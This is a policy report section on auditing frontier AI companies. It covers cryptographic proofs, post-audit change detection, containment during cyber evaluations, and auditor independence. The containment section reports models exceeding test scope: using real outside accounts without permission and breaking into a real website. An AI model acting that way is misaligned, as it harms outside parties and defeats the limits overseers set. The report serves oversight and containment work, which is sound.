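Suppose a frontier model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and an auditor wants proofs for 1,000 tests of 1,000 tokens each. At FlashProve's speed, one chip would need about 16 hours to produce them. *Sable* took 6 to 11 times as long per parameter on a model of this type, so the proofs would take between four days and a week. Either would be practical for an audit, but nobody has shown that these speeds hold for a model too large for one chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, still describes such systems as early-stage infrastructure.

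The company can save time by proving only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the company first commits to the whole computation and then proves a random sample of the model's layers. The researchers scaled this method to a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run. However, sampling weakens the guarantee. If the company has falsified one of 80 layers and the auditor checks 8, she has a 10% chance of catching it.

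### A correct answer to the wrong question

In the review panel example, the company could have invented its list. The proof shows that the sealed list obeys the rule, but not that those panels reviewed those runs, that they read anything before approving them, or that there was no seventh run. More rounds wouldn't help, because the proof doesn't test any of these things.

Proofs about models have the same limitation. A company might prove that a committed model refused 999 of 1,000 harmful requests. The auditor still has to judge whether the requests were hard enough and whether the one failure was a rude joke or usable instructions for making a weapon. She also has to check that customers are using the committed model. *zkLLMPoT* uses a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers for its proof, so she would need evidence that the copy behaves like the original.

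This matters most when a company chooses the statement, because it can pick one that is easy to prove. Readers who know little about cryptography may then take the proof as a sign that the company is safe. For a first trial, auditors should write the statement themselves and publish it in plain language next to the proof.

### Keeping the model inside the test

Auditors who test a model's ability to attack computers also have to protect everyone outside the test. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits in two external cyber evaluations, both separate from the Hugging Face attack. Both times, the testers ran the models with reduced safeguards.

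Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access so that the agents could work as a real attacker would. The testers named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but they didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. The institute found 19 events outside the scope of the test. In two of them, an OpenAI model used real outside accounts and services without permission. Another developer's models were responsible for the rest. The institute took longer to notice the activity than to contain it. The evaluation began on 25 July, and the institute noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

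The other case happened at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cybersecurity. Its test environment was supposed to be offline, and the models were told in their instructions that it was, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The name of an invented target happened to match a real website's address, and a model broke into the real site without having to break out of the test environment, apparently mistaking the site for part of the exercise.

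Simple precautions would have helped. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".test" and ".example" so that they never belong to real sites, and testers can use them for invented targets. Testers can also give agents copies of approved tools instead of a live connection. If a test needs the internet, testers should state in the instructions what the agents may do there and block everything else at the network level, because a model may misread the instructions.

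Secrecy makes it harder to contain a model during a test. In Google's trial, the company could see neither the prompts nor the answers. That was acceptable for a chatbot answering questions, but if an agent can run code, the people who know the model best won't be able to see if it does something dangerous. The parties could put a monitor inside the enclave that raises an alarm without revealing the test. Whoever hosts the enclave can already switch it off, and the agreement should let the other side demand a shutdown too.

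Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave might stop a misbehaving model automatically. If the model altered its own weights or its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt. But attestation usually records only the software loaded at launch, so engineers would have to add repeated checks to catch later changes. A model can also do harm through a connection it is allowed to use, without changing any software.

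OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and handles requests for internet access, login details, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. A trial plan should settle these points before the model arrives. Engineers should also test the environment by running a harmless program in place of the model and having it try to contact an outside server they control. If the server receives any message, the environment isn't ready.

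## Detecting changes after the audit

A company keeps changing its systems after the auditors have finished testing them, and these changes can cause problems even without a new model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) reached users of xAI's Grok three times in 2025 because of rogue employees or bad updates. The same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models. The bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

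Different changes undo different findings and leave different traces.

| Change | Finding it could undo | Trace inside the company | Would queries from outside reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers train the model further and switch to the new checkpoint | The model lacks a dangerous ability | A different weights file | Usually |
| Someone edits the system prompt | The chatbot doesn't encourage emotional dependence | A different prompt file | Perhaps |
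| Someone loosens a classifier that blocks harmful requests | The filters withstand a determined attacker | Different filter settings | Only if the queries come close to what the filter blocks |
| The model gets a new tool, such as one that runs code | The model can't affect outside systems | A longer list of permissions | Only if a query gives the model a reason to use the tool |
| A team starts using the model for a new internal task | No model can alter the logs of its own actions | Possibly nothing except access logs | No |

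An auditor who watches only the weights will miss four of these five changes.

### Checking from the inside

Auditors with inside access can compare files exactly. At the end of the audit, they calculate a separate hash, or fingerprint, for the weights, the system prompt, the filter settings, the list of tools and the rules that decide which model handles a request. If a hash later doesn't match, they will know which file to ask about. The company can hand over the hashes as cryptographic commitments, so the files themselves stay private.

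The auditors must also confirm that these files are the ones in use, which Brundage and colleagues expect from AAL-2 upwards. Whenever a server starts, the deployment software can record the time, the server's purpose and the hashes of everything it loaded, then sign the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Auditors compare these records with their own list. They also recalculate the hashes themselves on randomly chosen servers, in case a record was false from the start.

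A hash can't show how much a change matters. For example, a company may quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it costs less to run. The quantised file has a completely different hash, even if the two versions behave almost identically. Auditors should test each version that the company plans to use and keep a separate hash for each.

### Comparing answers from the outside

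An auditor who can only send queries has to detect changes to a model by comparing its answers. Because answers vary at random, one unfamiliar answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether two interfaces serve the same model.

They took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation of each. From each interface they collected about 10 answers per prompt, or 250 in all, and cut every answer off at 50 tokens. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both had the same token. The test then calculates

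distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers within a set, so the distance is close to zero. To learn how large the distance can get by chance, the researchers simulated the comparison 1,000 times with both sets drawn from the original model. They set the threshold so that an unchanged model would trigger a false alarm 5% of the time.

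In the median case, the test detected an altered model 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantised weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that a provider adds to a model's text). The test was much less likely to detect one mild form of quantisation. In a separate experiment, it detected further training more than half the time after only 42 steps.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces that offered Meta's Llama models, using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven served something different from the weights Meta had published, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Liang is a cofounder of Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of its interfaces passed. Gao and colleagues disclose his role and say Together learned of the research only when it became public.

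Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got weaker results with the method in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. When they quantised smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. They also found large distances between copies of the same model that ran on different software, so an alarm may mean only that the company updated its server software.

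A company could also swap the model for only some requests. If it sends a fraction q of all requests to a different model, the distance is q² times what a full swap would produce. If it swaps the model for 10% of requests, the auditor has to detect a distance one hundredth as large.

Closed models have no public weights to compare with, so auditors need to collect reference answers during the audit. They should collect far more than 250, because they will reuse the same answers in every later check, and an unrepresentative set would distort all of those checks in the same direction.

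### Cheaper tests for constant use

Later methods use far fewer tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In laboratory tests, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 91% of the time. It was worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that alters the weights very little.

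Chauvin and colleagues (2026) detect changes from a model's visible answers alone, because only 23% of the interfaces they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. They look for prompts where two tokens are equally likely to come first in the answer. With the model's randomness setting at zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these prompts can produce either of the two. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which only one token appears. With 5 such prompts and 3 answers to each, the method ranked changed models above unchanged ones about 90% of the time. Over 23 days it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial interfaces, and a provider's public changelog confirmed one of them.

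Three answers to one prompt would be far too few for a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever a token is missing. If both tokens are still equally likely, all three answers will match 25% of the time (2 × (1/2)³), causing a false alarm. Eleven answers would reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.1%.

Fingerprinting, a related technique, identifies a model by its characteristic behaviour or, as *AdaptPrint* (2026) explains, by internal information such as its weights if the tester can see them. Some fingerprinting methods are designed to ignore small changes to the model. They are suited to checking whether the company has substituted another known model, but not whether it has retrained the audited one.

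The laboratory tests of both cheaper methods changed only the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that there has been little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect new system prompts or filters. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens is unlikely to react to the letter "x", so auditors should also send some requests that the filter ought to block. They should vary the test prompts, because a company that recognised them could send them to the old version.

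### Nine false alarms a year

Suppose a check runs hourly, or 8,760 times a year, and has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. It would produce about nine false alarms a year for each system, or about 880 for 100 systems. If each takes four hours to investigate, that is nearly two people's full-time work. With a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly checks would produce about 440 false alarms a year for a single system.

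Real changes may be much rarer than false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 interfaces for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per interface per year. At that rate, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real, even if the hourly check caught every change. After repeated false alarms, staff may investigate new ones less carefully.

Auditors could wait for two alarms in a row before acting. This would cut false alarms to about one per system per century if the checks were independent, but a busy server can disturb several checks, so the true rate will be higher. The rule also misses anything that affects only one check, such as someone switching off a filter for 40 minutes. Auditors would do better to run a larger test immediately after the first alarm and rely on signed deployment records for very short changes.

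The 2025 study used a stricter rule. Every hour, the researchers compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also greater than 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. The first condition allows for interfaces that are always erratic, and the second screens out shifts too small to matter. Nobody knows how many real changes this rule missed. When the researchers asked some providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. An audit agreement should require answers to such questions within a fixed time.

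Comparing hashes causes a different kind of unnecessary alarm, because every routine update produces a mismatch. The company can prevent most of these alarms by notifying auditors before each change, so that only unannounced changes trigger an alert.

### Sending the evidence out safely

Any connection that carries these records to auditors could also give an attacker a way in. A data diode reduces this risk because it is a network device whose hardware can send data in only one direction. A firewall offers weaker protection, because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software can rewrite its rules. Nuclear power plants and classified government networks already use data diodes. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a diode built from about $70 of fibre-optic parts, with tape over the port that could have sent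 data back. Some commercial versions cost more than $100,000.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using one to send auditors a small, agreed amount of information, such as confirmation that a data centre is still running the audited model. This blocks incoming commands but doesn't stop secrets from leaking out. Baker and colleagues suggest physical limits on how much monitoring devices can transmit. At 1,000 bytes an hour, a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take more than 200,000 years to leak, although a password could still leak in the first message.

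The receiver can't ask the sender to resend lost data. In Story and den Besten's tests, one common program completed only 93.89% of its transfers. At that rate, if the company sent each hourly report three times and the losses were independent, all three copies of a report would be lost about twice a year. Losses tend to come in clusters, so the company should send the copies some minutes apart. Auditors should treat a missing report as an alert, because unplugging the sender would be an easy way to hide a change.

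A diode also doesn't verify that a report is true. After an alert, auditors may want to see what the data centre was sending and receiving at the time. If the site has the boundary device described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which records hashes of this traffic, they could demand the data that produced a particular hash and have a secure facility check it.

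### Certificates that lapse

If the auditors find a serious change, their published conclusion should change too. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to be downgraded automatically when one no longer holds. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) also proposes suspending or revoking a certificate if a serious incident occurs, evidence proves inaccurate, or regulators change their thresholds. Regulators and insurers would see the change in a public log that nobody could secretly edit.

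A small update shouldn't void a whole audit. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. If the company replaces a filter, the finding that the filters withstand attackers lapses, but the finding that the model knows little about pathogens stays valid because auditors tested the model with the filters off. Srivastava says nobody has validated the scheme in practice, and it works only if the lists are right. If an auditor leaves a tool off a finding's list, the finding won't lapse when that tool changes.

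Lapsing certificates could also discourage repairs. A company that discovers a hole in its filter on Friday might leave it open until Monday to avoid losing its certificate over the weekend. A certificate could instead allow emergency fixes. The affected finding would be marked "under review" and withdrawn if nobody retested it within perhaps 14 days. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends writing such procedures into the assurance plan before the system goes into use.

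### How often to check

Brundage and colleagues match the timing of checks to how fast things change.

| What auditors check | When |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, procedures for releases and incidents | Every year or half-year |
| Training runs, further training, releases, incidents | Whenever one happens |
| Live behaviour, configuration, how people use the system | Continuously |

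A change that happens at a random time goes unnoticed for six months on average under yearly checks, or three under half-yearly ones. That delay may be acceptable for safety culture, which usually changes slowly. But in a single afternoon, a company can replace its head of safety or take away a reviewer's power to stop a release. Such decisions should trigger a separate review, and an embedded assessor might hear of them the same day.

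### What counts as a material change

AI auditors still have no equivalent of the thresholds that financial auditors use to decide which errors matter. The size of a change to the weights is a poor guide, since deleting one line from a filter's settings can matter without changing the weights. Statistical distance is not much better. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on a set of programming problems, the distance between the providers' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

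A change is better defined as material if it could reverse a finding. But auditors may not know whether it could until they repeat the test, which is what they hoped to avoid. A trial could start with a rough sorting rule. New weights, weaker filters, tools that act on outside systems, and new internal uses with wider permissions would always count as material. Moving an unchanged model to identical chips would require only a notice. Any change in between would require a short retest of the findings it might affect.

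Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers a model's refusal rate by half a percentage point, none may look material, but together they lower it by five points. Auditors should therefore compare each new version with the one they audited, as well as with the one before it. The alert rule in the 2025 study compares only neighbouring periods, so a slow enough drift would never trigger it.

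Companies will want some say in these rules because they know which updates are routine. But they shouldn't classify their own changes without review, since a company could then keep its certificate by calling every change minor.

### A trial on an internal system

Brundage and colleagues recommend trying change detection on an internal deployment. A developer could start with one coding assistant and run the trial for ten weeks.

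The auditors first record hashes of the assistant's weights, prompt, filters and permissions, and list which teams use it and for what purposes. Signed deployment records then go out through a data diode every hour. The auditors also run an hourly statistical check on the assistant's answers and review a daily summary of the access logs.

A separate team makes 50 undeclared changes, one each working day, with ten of each kind in the first table. Half last an hour and the rest all day. To avoid weakening real safeguards, the team makes the changes on a copy of the assistant that handles harmless tasks and has no access to other systems. On some days it also restarts servers or moves the model to different chips, so the auditors can see how often harmless events cause alarms.

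The auditors should report how many changes of each kind they found, how long each took to find, and whether the hashes, the statistical check or the access logs revealed it. Finding all ten changes of one kind would show with 95% confidence that the method detects at least 74% of such changes. New internal uses will probably be the hardest to detect, because a developer can use the same model with the same settings for a different task without changing any hash.

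A check run hourly for ten weeks runs 1,680 times, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it should produce one or two false alarms. Even if it produces none, the auditors can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 0.18%, or about 16 false alarms a year. They would need a longer trial before using the check on hundreds of systems.

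## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditors

An auditor who discovers an undisclosed change still has to report it, and the company she reports on may control her next contract. She can please the company without lying, by calling a failure a minor exception, accepting an explanation she would normally check, or leaving an awkward question for next year. Readers of her report would struggle to tell any of these choices from honest judgement.

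### How dependence bends findings

An audit firm's consulting contracts with a client can discourage it from reporting an unwelcome finding much more than the audit fee does. Suppose reporting such a finding raises the chance of losing the client by 10 percentage points. A firm that expects to earn $1 million a year in audit fees from that client for five years would lose $500,000 on average by reporting it. If the firm also sells the client $20 million of consulting a year over the same period, the expected loss rises to $10.5 million.

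Auditors can also have a personal stake in the result. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that people who leave AI companies to become assessors may still own shares they can't yet sell. An auditor with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if her report cut the share price by 5%. She may also hope to return to the industry at a salary that a non-profit can't match.

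Even an auditor who takes no money from a developer depends on it for access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. A company that disliked an auditor's last report could offer that auditor less time for the next one and blame the release schedule.

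### What Enron's auditor had to lose

Koivula and Tlaie cite the energy company Enron as a warning. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Early in 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to how Enron recorded certain deals, Enron complained and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account. In November 2001, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt the next month.

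Nobody can prove that Andersen would have stopped the fraud if its fees had been smaller. But Bass had spotted some of the problems, so lack of skill alone doesn't explain Andersen's failure.

The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires them and sets their fees. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the lead partner must hand over to someone else after five years. An audit firm must give up a client for a time if one of its auditors moves straight into a top finance job there. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors.

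AI companies could adopt most of these rules by contract. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which already hears disputes over access, could choose the assessors and set their budgets.

### Who can punish an unwelcome finding

Some of the best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked a sample of their readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as compliant than auditors chosen by the factories, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

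The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the rechecks. It's also easier to recheck a chimney than a judgement about whether a safety review was adequate. Still, a trial that copied the payment method without the rechecks would leave out something that may have caused much of the improvement.

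| Who pays | Who can punish an unwelcome finding | What would weaken the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **The audited company** | Its managers, by dropping the auditor or her firm's other contracts | A board committee hires the auditor for a fixed term |
| **A fund supported by several companies** | The companies together, by cutting contributions or influencing who runs the fund | Companies commit their money years ahead and have no veto over auditors |
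| **Philanthropists** | Donors, especially those who own shares in AI companies | Many donors, none of them essential |
| **An insurer** | The insurer, if it fears losing the client to a less demanding rival | The insurer has to pay for harm the auditor missed |
| **Government, through a levy on developers** | Politicians, by cutting the budget or replacing officials | A formula sets the levy, and officials serve fixed terms |

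In a voluntary audit, the company can also punish the auditor by restricting her access, no matter who pays her, so a better payment model removes only part of the pressure on her.

Koivula and Tlaie favour the pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. If an AAL-3 audit costs $5 million a year, even the smallest contribution would pay for two. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money. Its members are companies that the assessors would audit, so the founding rules would have to keep them from choosing who runs the fund.

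Insurers have a more direct reason to want auditors to find problems, because they have to pay for the accidents that audits fail to prevent. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system. But an AI disaster could be too large for any insurer to cover, and when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, governments had not yet settled insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies.

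### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes assessing models' alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, four times the largest contribution Koivula and Tlaie considered.

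Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). The deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

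Being a large customer might make Accenture harder to intimidate, because Anthropic would lose revenue if they stopped doing business. The bigger problem is that Accenture sells services to help other businesses adopt Claude, and a report that Claude is unsafe would make those services harder to sell. The evaluators know their colleagues do this work, so nobody at Anthropic would need to threaten them to discourage such a report.

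Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but Accenture would have much the same conflict if it assessed OpenAI.

Anthropic said it was paying for Accenture's embedded evaluation work because of the work's "importance and urgency", but that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

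These are good reasons to pay an evaluator directly while no fund exists, but they don't explain why the evaluator had to be a business partner. NPR reports that neither company's press release addressed the conflict of interest. Faculty may well have the expertise, since AI safety was a central theme of Accenture's decision to buy it, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition*. But putting evaluators in a specialist subsidiary protects them only if their budget and bonuses don't depend on how well the rest of Accenture sells Claude.

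On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the minimum terms, which are that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what it finds. Accenture clearly does not meet the term on other business. Anthropic can pay Accenture under these terms as long as the payments don't depend on the findings.

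The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators published the letter. Some of them could compete with Accenture for this work. Their self-interest doesn't make the rule a bad one, because financial auditors have had to follow a similar rule since 2002.

### Evaluators who take no money

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, a policy that would also cover its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It relies on donations from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, among others. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, but METR approved the final text.

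David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR does have such ties, including one to Jane Street, which bought Anthropic shares in 2024. METR also shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies, and it disclosed that people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. It acknowledged that working with unreleased models and receiving free computing gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

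An auditor with a friend at Anthropic probably has less reason to soften a report than one whose business depends on selling Claude. But outsiders can't measure either influence, and METR's openness about its ties doesn't remove them.

Transluce is also refusing payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Apollo Research, which is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion, earlier tested OpenAI's methods of training models not to scheme. That experience should help its team ask better questions, but Apollo may be reluctant to find a flaw that it missed the first time.

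According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer could still influence an assessor far more than any fee.

When OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, it has good reason to look for ties to its rivals, but less reason to object to someone who owns OpenAI shares or hopes to work there. Somebody outside the company should check for these ties to OpenAI.

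### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its trial at OpenAI.

SecureBio's disclosure about OpenAI's Astra model shows how much such a standard can achieve. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model but SecureBio got four, even though AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Readers of the disclosure can see how short the test was, but the standard gave SecureBio no power to demand more time. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, so the profession is writing its own rules, and a trial should have someone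 outside the profession check the answers.

Disclosing a conflict of interest also does not remove it. A cooling-off period addresses one kind of conflict by making people wait before they move between an auditor and a developer. Brundage and colleagues want these periods to apply to moves in both directions, because an auditor may be lenient with former colleagues or a future employer. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

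If a cooling-off rule only delays an auditor's first day at the company she audits, she can negotiate her salary there while she is still writing the report, so the rule should ban job talks as well. It should also apply to organisations, because a ban on hiring individual auditors would achieve little if OpenAI could buy an audit firm a month after receiving the firm's report.

### Too few auditors

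Strict rules are harder to apply in a small field. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, said people with the necessary expertise have probably met during their careers.

Six companies signed the White House accord. If each hosted four teams the size of Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI, the teams would need 144 people in total. If a fifth of them left each year, auditors would have to recruit about 29 replacements a year, and many of the best candidates would be former employees of AI developers who had to wait out a cooling-off period.

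Audit teams can ease the shortage by letting a recent OpenAI employee audit Google but not OpenAI. Specialists with declared ties can also advise a lead auditor who has no such ties and is the only one to sign the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting for teams that lack a particular skill. Some audit work doesn't require AI expertise. For example, an experienced financial auditor may be better than a machine-learning researcher at spotting a backdated review.

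They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialty endorsements, so that an organisation could qualify to test biological risks without qualifying to do compute accounting. If the programme starts before anyone knows which methods work, it may keep newcomers out while certifying only that auditors know the current methods. A practical exam would help, and it could test whether auditors find discrepancies planted in records.

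Using several teams at once puts more strain on the supply of auditors, but it makes hiding a finding riskier for each team, because another may publish it. This works only if the teams examine some of the same things. OpenAI's four assessors are studying different questions, so one is unlikely to expose what another left out, although hiring all four is a sensible way to get the "diverse expertise and approaches" that ITPro quotes OpenAI as wanting. A company that hires several teams could also invite back only the friendliest one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

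### Auditing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would have the final say over its standards. The non-profit could act faster than a government agency while still having some public authority.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year. Its inspectors check the files of finished audits to see whether the evidence supports the auditors' opinions. Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm can't punish it by withdrawing business.

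The board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those reviewed in 2024. The board tends to choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspectors can find weak work that clients and investors may never notice, but such work is still common two decades after the Enron reforms.

Supervisors face some of the same temptations as auditors. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG used the lists to revise its files, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI oversight body would need cooling-off rules that make its staff wait before joining the audit firms it supervises.

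A body supervising AI auditors would also have a harder job than the PCAOB, because the auditors' files may contain model designs or details of security weaknesses. Its inspectors would probably have to read the files on the developer's premises, and the developer would want to vet the inspectors. Vetting them would give the developer some influence over its auditors' supervisors too.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of how good the audits and auditors are, a first step that needs no new law. For a single trial, two experienced reviewers could spend two weeks reading the auditors' working papers. At an assumed $2,000 a day each, this would cost $40,000, or roughly 7% to 13% of the estimated cost of an AAL-1 audit.

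### Rules for a first trial

A trial can begin before a pooled fund is set up. The company can pay a fixed fee to a third party before work begins, and the third party releases the money when the auditors deliver a complete report, whatever its findings. If the auditors decline payment, the company should likewise fix their computing budget and access before work begins.

The lead auditor's organisation should have no other significant business with the company during the trial or for a year afterwards. That would rule out Accenture as lead auditor at Anthropic. Accenture could still help Anthropic test its own models, as long as nobody calls the result an independent audit.

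Everyone on the audit team should declare shares, previous jobs and close relationships with company staff to a reviewer whom the company didn't choose. No one who owns shares in the company should sign the conclusion. For a year after the report, the company shouldn't hire team members or buy their organisation. A second team with different funders should repeat the work on at least one important claim.

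Formal accreditation and a permanent oversight body can wait until there are enough finished audits to learn from. Regular rotation of assessors can wait too, because none has been embedded in an AI company long enough to grow too close to it.

Auditors who hope to be hired for a second stage have a reason to be lenient in the first, so repeat business needs attention from the start. If the company promises the second stage to the same team, and makes that stage depend on how many planted discrepancies the auditors find, a lenient report would gain them nothing.

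## What governments can add

A company can abandon rules it agreed to for a trial, and its auditors can then do little except report it. A government can demand records, prosecute anyone who falsifies them, and send inspectors who have read classified intelligence about the people trying to steal a model. So far, governments have used very little of this power to examine frontier developers.

### Powers that no contract can supply

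The power to compel evidence works best with a deadline and a penalty for missing it. California alleges that its subpoenas to OpenAI produced almost nothing useful, and a court may need months to settle the argument. A nuclear operator that stalled its inspectors for that long would risk its licence, but frontier developers in the United States and Europe don't need a licence to train a model.

Governments can also punish lies. A manager who signs a false attestation for a private auditor may have broken a contract. Under US federal law, someone who knowingly makes a material false statement in a matter before a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. A trial audit could probably use this penalty without a new law if the company also filed its attestations with an agency. The threat of prison won't help if the person who signs believes a colleague's false account.

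Some audit questions depend on classified knowledge. To judge whether model weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service, an auditor needs to know what that service can do, and only people with a security clearance may find out. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is true of most outside testers today, but a private audit team could include a few cleared people. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving developers more access to the government's penetration testers, who break into systems to find their weaknesses, and to its programmes for vetting staff.

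Officials can sometimes share a conclusion without revealing the secret information behind it. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that a conversation concerned nuclear weapons, and Anthropic used it to build a filter. An audit that relies on such help requires an additional trust assumption, because readers can't check the intelligence and may not learn what it was about.

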